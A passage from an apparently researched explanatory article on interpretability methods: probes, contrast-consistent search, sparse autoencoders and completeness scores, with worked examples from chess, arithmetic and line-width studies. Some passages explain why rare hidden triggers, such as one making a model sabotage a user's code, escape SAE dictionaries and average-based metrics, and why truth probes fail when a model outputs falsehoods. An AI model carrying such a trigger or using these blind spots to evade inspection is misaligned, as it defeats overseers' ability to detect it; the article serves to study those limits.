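| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can learn something from these examples than that they learned 13 specific concepts.

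One puzzle shows why nobody could have listed such a concept beforehand. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen several moves later. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the researchers struggled to describe what this puzzle had in common with the others for the same concept, so they had examples of the concept before they had any rule for labelling positions.

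The evidence that the concepts are new to humans is indirect. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. This is consistent with AlphaZero's games containing something that human games lack, but it doesn't identify a concept. The grandmasters also solved a quarter of the puzzles before seeing any solutions, so they could already find at least some of the moves.

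### Numbers as digits and circles

When a model represents numbers, size is the natural variable to probe for. Earlier probes produced estimates that correlated highly with the true values but rarely gave the exact number, which a model needs for arithmetic. So even if a linear probe's predictions rise steadily with the number, the model may not store numbers along a single scale.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes that Llama 3 8B made when adding several numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% of the errors involved just one digit. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to give an answer such as 633 or 823 than a near miss such as 831 or 834, which noise on a single scale should produce.

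This suggested probing for each digit separately. They placed the ten values of a digit d evenly around a circle, at

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

and trained probes to predict those two coordinates. On numbers outside the training set, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

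That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because neighbouring points are 36 degrees apart on the digit circle and only 0.18 degrees apart on the larger one. Results for other number bases are more convincing, because bases 9 and 11 require about the same precision as base 10, yet accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically no higher than 20%.

Levy and Geva also changed the digits in the model's representation of a number. Adding 5 to a digit moves it halfway round the circle, which reverses the sign of both coordinates. Doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. When the model had to add zero to the edited number, it gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. An edit based on a single scale gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but Levy and Geva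 acknowledge that the many failed edits could mean the model also represents the same number in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations rose almost in a straight line with the number, which on its own would support the single scale. They then used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each interval, and found strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They described each number a by its size and its position on four circles:

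a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix.

Circles are useful because they turn adding numbers into adding angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Larger periods help recover the rest of the number.

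To test which parts of the representation matter, they patched a reconstruction of the correct first number's activation into a GPT-J run with a different first number. They then measured how far the score of the correct answer rose:

| What the reconstruction used | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The entire activation | 8.34 |
| The line and four circles | 7.21 |
| The four circles | 6.83 |
| The nine leading principal components | 6.13 |
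| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Adding the line to the circles raised the score by only 0.38. A probe for size would therefore have found a real feature that contributes little to addition beyond what the circles provide. The circles already include some information about size, since the circle with T = 100 gives each number below 100 its own position.

The helix did worse than the nine principal components when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or to solve a simple equation. The activations must therefore contain something relevant to those tasks that the helix leaves out.

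The two studies also describe the tens differently. On Levy and Geva's tens circle, 30 and 39 share a point, and 40 is 36 degrees further round. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with T = 100, 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart. Because the two positions are strongly correlated, a successful probe for one doesn't rule out the other. Researchers knew that size was the wrong candidate, but they still had more than one plausible replacement.

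### Counting characters in a line

Some text has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a language model trained on it learns to predict where each line ends. In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. A space and "tin" would bring the total to 46, which fits. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

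The number of characters so far is an obvious candidate, and a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985. But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than the straight line that the probe's result suggested, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

A linear probe can succeed on a curve like this without revealing its shape. If a count θ appears in the activations as the helix (cos θ, sin θ, θ), a probe that reads the third coordinate predicts θ perfectly but ignores the circle formed by the other two.

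Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both the character count and the line width on curves, and uses the shape of these curves to calculate how many characters are left. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line it up with the other. Each of these heads responds most strongly when the number of characters left falls within a particular range, and several heads with different ranges together give a more precise estimate. Describing the count as a straight line gives its value correctly but leaves out how the model compares it with the line width.

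Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task using only probes and patching, and report that they "did not make much progress". They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made progress with a dictionary of 10 million features learned without labels, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features responded to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and together they traced the curve.

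Interventions supported the new account. Deleting the curve's dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

Later studies suggest caution about the exact shape and about the features' names. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's activations for counts from 20 to 300 and obtained an R² of only 0.18. Deleting the helix's dimensions had little effect within the usual range of line widths but increased errors on wider lines. In open-weight models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features that respond most strongly around particular positions, but automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. A known feature can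 therefore still appear on the candidate list under the wrong name.

### How often the first guess is wrong

These cases show that sensible first guesses can mislead, but not how often they do. Researchers are more likely to publish a surprising representation than to report that the obvious label was correct, which would make the problem look more common than it is. On the other hand, researchers could recognise these mistakes because the tasks have exact rules. In ordinary text, a probe for a slightly wrong concept may score well for years without anyone noticing.

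The obvious candidates were also usually close to the variables researchers found. A piece's colour can be worked out from its ownership and whose turn it is, a number's size is related to both digits and circles, and many human chess concepts were decodable from AlphaZero. Networks may usually use variables close to familiar ones, or researchers may mostly find variables close to where they started looking. The second possibility remains open because some of AlphaZero's factors are unexplained.

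To estimate how often first guesses fail, researchers would have to record their guesses for a representative sample of networks before studying them, then compare those guesses with a complete account of the variables each network uses. No such account exists even for Othello-GPT, whose late-game shortcuts remain unidentified.

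## Methods that search for features without naming them first

Neel Nanda found better labels for Othello-GPT because one neuron fired in a pattern that a person could interpret. Researchers can't count on finding such a neuron, so they have developed methods for finding candidate features from the activations. Some of these methods start from a coarse label, some from a logical condition that the feature should meet, and some from only a large collection of activations.

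### Latent subclass learning: dividing a coarse label

Belinkov's review mentioned one attempt to reduce the need for labels, latent subclass learning, which Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) introduced in *Asking without Telling*. The researcher labels each input only yes or no. In one task, the label recorded whether a phrase was a named entity, such as the name of a person, a place or a date. The probe learned to recognise entities and had to sort them into types without labels for the types.

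Instead of one weighted sum of the activation x, the probe computes N, one for each latent class:

P(yes | x) = S / (1 + S), where S = exp(W₁x) + exp(W₂x) + … + exp(W_N x).

Suppose there are two classes, and a phrase's sums for them are 2 and −1. Then S = 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76, and the phrase is an entity with probability 0.89. The phrase goes into the first class because that class contributes 95% of S. Training raises S for entities and lowers it for other phrases, but the labels don't determine which class it should come from.

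Without added penalties, the probe puts nearly all phrases into a few classes, so Michael and colleagues added two to the loss. One falls as the phrases spread over more classes, and the other falls as the probe assigns each phrase to a class with higher probability. With both penalties, a probe on BERT effectively used 7.0 of the 32 available classes for named entities, compared with 2.9 without the penalties and 9.7 types in the human annotation.

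The classes that emerged from ELMo reproduced the annotators' "person" category with a score of 0.81 out of 1, although the probe's labels did not mention people. BERT scored 0.48, because its classes tended to mix people with countries and nationalities. But BERT did better than ELMo on dates, scoring 0.70 against 0.38. Neither model's classes matched laws, languages or events.

Other classes differed from the annotation. The annotators separated ordinary numbers such as "three" from ordinals such as "third". In both models, the probes grouped ordinary numbers up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger numbers in their own group. The probes also split semantic roles much more finely than the annotators had, with the equivalent of 18.7 evenly used classes in BERT and 22.4 in ELMo, compared with 8.7 in the annotation. Much of the splitting affected the main participants in an event.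 Their annotated roles mean different things for different verbs, so a finer division is plausible.

A supervised probe can score well on "person" by fitting weak traces of it. A category that emerges without its label is better evidence that the distinction is prominent in the activations. The absence of a class is weak evidence, however, and Michael and colleagues describe their test as "high specificity" but "low power". The coarse label also limits which categories can emerge, since dividing named entities will not reveal whether a sentence is polite. Michael and colleagues also used trial runs to choose the strengths of the two penalties that agreed best with existing annotation, which favours familiar categories.

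### Contrast-consistent search: a logical condition instead of labels

Even a coarse label requires someone who knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model outputs something false or people can't check the answer. They hoped to recognise truth by the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They expected few other features in a language model to satisfy that condition.

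Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". The researcher records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

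[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias towards one option, and probes trained on labels were right 83.7% of the time. In one test, the prompt began with questions followed by wrong answers. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues still used labels to decide which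 end of each probe's direction meant "true", because the loss doesn't determine this. They scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, though they also sketched a way to settle this without labels.

### Why the method returns whatever is prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property satisfies the logical condition. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This letter-counting probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and the same proof works for any other h that takes only the values 0 and 1.

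A second theorem covers probes that give less extreme probabilities, using a version of the loss that treats yes and no alike. Given any trained probe and any other way of classifying the questions, one can replace the probe's p with 1 − p for both statements wherever the two disagree. The new probe gives the other classification and has the same loss.

The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find it. But Cover's theorem implies that linear probes can express far more classifications than anyone could list, and this loss doesn't favor truth over the others. The outcome then depends on which feature training reaches most easily.

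Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the researchers instead inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment, although in that case a probe could also succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

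In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. When the text to classify was about a company, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and clustering, mostly predicted the right answer. Ordinary changes of wording also affected accuracy, which rose on questions designed to attract common misconceptions when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation. A probe trained on labels worked well in all of the experiments, so the activations must still have contained the right answers.

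Contrast-consistent search also agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Principal component analysis does not use logical consistency, so the consistency condition, which was supposed to identify truth, probably contributes little.

Collin Burns had suggested that only a few features would satisfy the condition, so a researcher could go through them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. If they are right, the researcher still needs a list of candidate features to rule out everything that only resembles truth.

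Newer methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, with a prompt that specified which to judge. Most methods followed political leaning regardless of the prompt, because it was more salient in the model. Toxicity had the same effect in comments from a news site. Combining several unsupervised probes, in the hope that one would find the right feature, helped only partly. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did no better than chance when the desired concept wasn't salient at all. The task was to predict which of two poems someone preferred, and the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

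### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for one feature with a search for a whole dictionary of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the standard form in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. For an activation h, the encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and the decoder adds up the active entries:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

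ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training minimises a loss such as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries.

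Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for words that start with S, and the second is 1 for the word "short". The activation for "snake" is (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). In a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), "snake" activates the first entry and "short" activates both. With activities of 1 and λ = 0.1, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 0.1 for "snake" and 0.2 for "short". Activities of 0.95 would do slightly better, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error they introduce. Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues trained some with up to 98,304 entries on GPT-2, whose layers have 768 dimensions.

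The same loss explains why SAEs favour features with high variance. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of inputs and moves the activation a distance s along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the rest. Giving that feature an entry reduces the average loss by

p(s − λ/2)²

if s is greater than λ/2, and by nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a feature that appears in half of all inputs with s = 1 saves 0.45. One that moves the activations a third as far, like the hard feature in the planted networks, saves 0.04. A trigger that appears in one input in 10,000 saves less than 0.001 even if it moves the activation three times as far as the first feature. When entries are scarce, features of this kind lose out, whatever their effect on the model's output.

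### How the entries get their names

Training gives each entry a direction but no name. To name an entry, a researcher collects texts that activate it strongly and texts that don't, and asks a language model what the first group has in common. The researcher then tests this description by using it to predict which new texts activate the entry. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each description on 100 texts that activated the entry and 100 that did not. For dictionaries with about 32,000 entries, the descriptions averaged 0.72 out of 1.

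A good description doesn't prove that the entry corresponds to something the network learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which entries from SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights also received plausible descriptions. That transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, which may be enough to produce entries that look meaningful.

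### Splitting and absorption

A second way to describe "short" keeps the first entry but points the second along (1, 1), scaled to length one. The word now needs only the second entry, with an activity of 1.41, so its loss falls from 0.2 to 0.14. The encoder can switch off the first entry for this word by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the entry for "starts with S" no longer responds to "short", even though the word starts with S.

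Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, and found it in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an entry looked like a detector for words that start with S and responded to most of them, but not to "short". A different entry, for the word "short", pointed slightly in the direction of "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as large as the main entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active on "short" as the main entry usually was on other S words, so it contributed about as much. When they removed that component, deleting the "short" entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

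The errors are in texts that don't activate the main entry, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would miss them. Chanin and colleagues found them by training a linear probe for each first letter and checking where it disagreed with the SAE. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. The researchers had to choose a feature in advance and label it to find what the discovery method had missed.

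Splitting is a milder change. A small dictionary may have one entry for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate entries for capital and lower-case L. Both descriptions are correct, and the researcher can recover the general feature by combining the entries.

Larger dictionaries can also merge several features into one entry. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, but each object then activates two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with nine entries, although they add no information. To test for this merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE split an entry for Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people.

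They also moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some only duplicated existing entries, but others improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. No size was best in both respects, and they conclude that the choice of size is subjective. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a dictionary with fewer entries than the model has concepts will miss some concepts or make them share an entry, while one with more will have unused or duplicate entries. Choosing the right size would therefore require knowing the number of concepts beforehand.

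### Dependence on the random seed

SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%.

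Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of entries unique to one dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other. Some of these had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A researcher who trained only one SAE could easily have missed the entry for country names.

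The overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. It was also higher for older SAEs with a penalty on activity than for those that keep the k most active entries, which helps explain why earlier studies of small dictionaries reported over 90% agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained a higher figure than Paulo and Belrose when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most entries reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The smaller dictionaries and a looser test, which compared only decoder directions, probably account for part of the difference between the two studies.

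Deleting unstable entries damaged the model's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Instability is therefore less of a concern for a researcher who wants the features that matter most on ordinary text than for one looking for a rare trigger, which would also have little effect on average.

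Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differed. Their simulations with known features produced the same pattern. This can happen with a circle such as the one for digits, which lies in a plane that any two perpendicular directions within it describe equally well. Two runs could therefore find the same plane without sharing any features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so a dictionary's overall scores don't reveal the problem.

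### Whether there are atomic features to find

These results could mean that no single correct set of features exists, or that the SAEs so far have been the wrong size. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues supports the second explanation. It predicts that dictionaries recover features from most to least common, and it implies that a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its special cases.

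They tested this with text that starts with particular letters. In a dictionary of 512 entries, a single entry caught at least 88% of the examples for each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry still caught every "ah" but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". Those three now had entries of their own. In much larger dictionaries, an entry for "a" in general became accurate again. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at a time, the dip in accuracy disappeared, so too much sparsity may have caused the splitting.

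Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or the sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Peng and colleagues used models that produce one vector for a whole text, whereas Chanin and colleagues studied activations at single words. When one feature always implies another, the theory predicts only that some entry will be active on the right inputs, not that its direction will be unique. This is because part of the general feature's direction can move into the specific one, much as in the example of "short".

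*Tree SAE* (2026) changes the design by learning a hierarchy of features instead of a flat list. It measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter tasks that Chanin and colleagues used, so the evidence for improvement still comes from features that someone has named.

### The dispute over whether SAEs are useful

In early 2025, two large comparisons tested SAEs on concepts that researchers had already chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one set of classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the activity of SAE entries. The SAE classifiers did not outperform the ones trained on the model's activations, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

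In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared ways to detect and steer 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simple methods, including a linear probe and simply asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE. For steering, which means making a model's output contain a concept, prompting and further training both worked better than increasing the activity of an SAE entry. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Nanda later described the team's wider move from ambitious reverse engineering to work it could test on concrete tasks in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

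Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that both comparisons tested the wrong ability. A researcher who already knows the concept can train a probe or write a prompt, but an SAE is useful when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is. Their main example is hypothesis generation. Given news headlines and how many people clicked on each, a researcher trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, finds the entries that best predict clicks, and then names them. Researchers can use the same procedure to look for concepts that separate the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. The paper also cites work at Anthropic that used a method related to the SAE to study which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

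Peng, Movva and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise. Their examples from headlines include protests, economic inequality and cats. Using an SAE to pick the right concept out of thousands saves the researcher from testing them all. But this does not show that an SAE can find a concept outside human vocabulary, and the naming step would make such a concept hard to report.

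The headline example is also about readers. An entry that predicts clicks is evidence of which headlines people choose, but the language model that supplied the representations might not use that entry. Prediction also does not show that the concept causes the clicks, since another concept that occurs in the same headlines may cause them. Evidence about models has to come from work like Anthropic's. In the character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues, for example, a learned dictionary succeeded where probes and patching had not.

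The negative results also matter for discovery, because researchers can use known concepts to test whether a method would have found them. If no entry reliably tracks "starts with S", a researcher who had never thought of first letters would get a distorted version of that feature. The first-letter tests measure this directly, but Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison doesn't, because a classifier may combine many entries. Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. Researchers can't use the lost information for discovery either, and how much SAEs lose can be measured.

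Some results for known concepts do favor SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering, and Peng, Movva and colleagues cite other positive findings. Their distinction is a sound guide to which tool to try first. It supports using SAEs to propose candidates, but not treating the list as complete.

### Where the choice moves

All of these methods still require the researcher to choose a dataset or a loss, but not to name a feature. Latent subclass learning, for example, could find the distinction between small and large numbers without anyone having to think of that distinction first. But the researcher often can't tell which features a particular dataset or loss has excluded.

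The directions an SAE learns depend heavily on its training text. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared only 26% to 59% of their directions, though this was far more than the median of 1% for principal component analysis. If a trigger never appears in the training text, an SAE cannot learn an entry from its effects.

Changing the loss changes which features an SAE learns. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs with an objective aimed at features that matter for the model's output, which should reduce the preference for high-variance features. Its results held across two random seeds. But the objective measures a feature's importance only on the training inputs, so the choice of data matters more.

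Even a good dictionary is too long to read in full. At one minute per entry, 131,072 entries would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, so researchers rank the entries by some criterion. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) looks for entries related to a persona by comparing a model's responses to contrasting prompts. For a persona fond of numbers, the top entries included one for citing dubious statistics, but also one for a mixture of safety refusals and borderline harmful content, which had no clear connection to the persona. The procedure works for any behaviour that contrasting prompts can bring out, but someone has to think of the behaviour before writing the prompts.

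Naming the features after the search narrows the result again. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, objects that fixing the number of directions and then attaching generated labels produces a flat dictionary, with little information about how its features relate and no guarantee that they are basic units of meaning. Some features are also harder to capture in a short label. The researchers who discovered the concept behind AlphaZero's bishop move struggled to put it into words. An automatic description of it would probably score badly, and a researcher who kept only the well-described entries would discard the concept.

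## Measuring how much a set of features leaves out

Researchers can partly measure what a list of features leaves out without knowing what is missing. They can check how much of a network's behaviour the listed features reproduce, how much of its activations those features reconstruct, or how many members of a known set the list includes. A list can score well on one measure and badly on another.

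### The completeness score

Ten concepts may each appear important to a model and still be too few to explain its predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score to detect this. They split a network at one layer and measure how far each activation extends along the direction of each listed concept, setting values below a threshold to zero. A small network g then tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers alone, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from the result. If A_list is the best accuracy that any g can reach,

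completeness = (A_list − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

Suppose the listed features give 85% accuracy, the full model 92% and guessing 50%. Completeness is then (85 − 50) / (92 − 50) = 35/42, or about 0.83. A score of 0 means the list does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it matches the model.

In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, reached a completeness of 0.97, which by the formula corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%.

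Completeness differs from the share of features on the list. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the parity of m independent yes-or-no features. As with the hard feature in the planted networks, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the output, so a list with nine of ten features has a completeness of 0.

A list can also score well with the wrong features. Suppose the network outputs u in the earlier example, where z and u agree on 90% of inputs. A list containing only z would predict the output with 90% accuracy and have a completeness of (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8, even though the network never uses z.

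Accuracy can hide disagreements too, because the formula compares both sets of predictions with the correct labels, not with each other. In the 0.83 example, the full model is wrong on 8% of inputs and the list on 15%. With two possible answers, they could disagree on as few as 7% of inputs or as many as 23%. Authors who want to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes should also report how often the two agree.

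### Features too rare to affect an average

Suppose a feature is active on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. Leaving it out can change average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. In the worked example, that changes completeness by at most 0.01/42, or about 0.0002. The limit is the same whether the feature changes the spelling of a word or makes the model sabotage a user's code.

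*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows where the rarity enters. For a single yes-or-no concept c and a model whose output h is +1 or −1, it proves that the main term of the completeness score, the best accuracy attainable from the concept, is

½ + ½ Σ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where the sum covers both values ℓ of the concept. Each value counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Consider a trigger that appears in one input in 10,000 and always makes the output +1, while the output is evenly split on all other inputs. The sum is 1 × 0.0001 + 0 × 0.9999, so the result is 0.50005. The trigger completely controls the model when it appears, but knowing about it is worth almost nothing on average.

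Random error would hide an effect this small. Yeh and colleagues tested their film concepts on 12,500 reviews. For a model with 92% accuracy, the standard error at that sample size is about 0.24 percentage points, 24 times the largest effect the rare feature could have. There is also a 29% chance that the feature would not appear in the sample at all.

Yeh and colleagues define a separate score for each output class, which helps if a rare feature produces a rare output that someone has labelled. Per-class scores wouldn't help with a trigger that makes a model write slightly worse code, since nobody has labelled that code as a separate class.

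### How much of the activation a dictionary rebuilds

Researchers can also measure what is missing from the activations themselves. If ĥ is an SAE's reconstruction of an activation h, the usual measure of what the SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 entries active on a typical token.

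Variance is a poor guide to importance, as Salfati's results for GPT-2 showed. Researchers therefore also insert ĥ into the model in place of h and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report the share of loss recovered, compared with deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_SAE) / (L_deleted − L_model).

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the normal model, 10.0 with the activation deleted and 2.4 with the SAE's output in its place. The share of the loss recovered is 7.6/8, or 95%, but perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, still rises by about half, from 7.4 to 11.0. Deleting an activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can recover most of the loss, so authors should report the losses as well as the percentage.

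### What is in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map from activations to the SAE error h − ĥ and tested it on new activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction φ and strength α, then αφ appears in both the activation and the error, so a linear map can predict that part of the error. A component that involves many directions at once can also be linearly predictable, so a predictable error doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

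The map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Another linear map predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher could therefore use a small SAE to find texts that a larger one is likely to cover poorly, without knowing which features those texts contain.

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the linear map could not predict. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were slightly harder to describe. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that nonlinear error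 contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless.

Whether SAE errors seem unusually harmful depends on what they are compared with. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. The difference disappeared in later studies that replaced the random changes with changes in the direction from one real activation to another.

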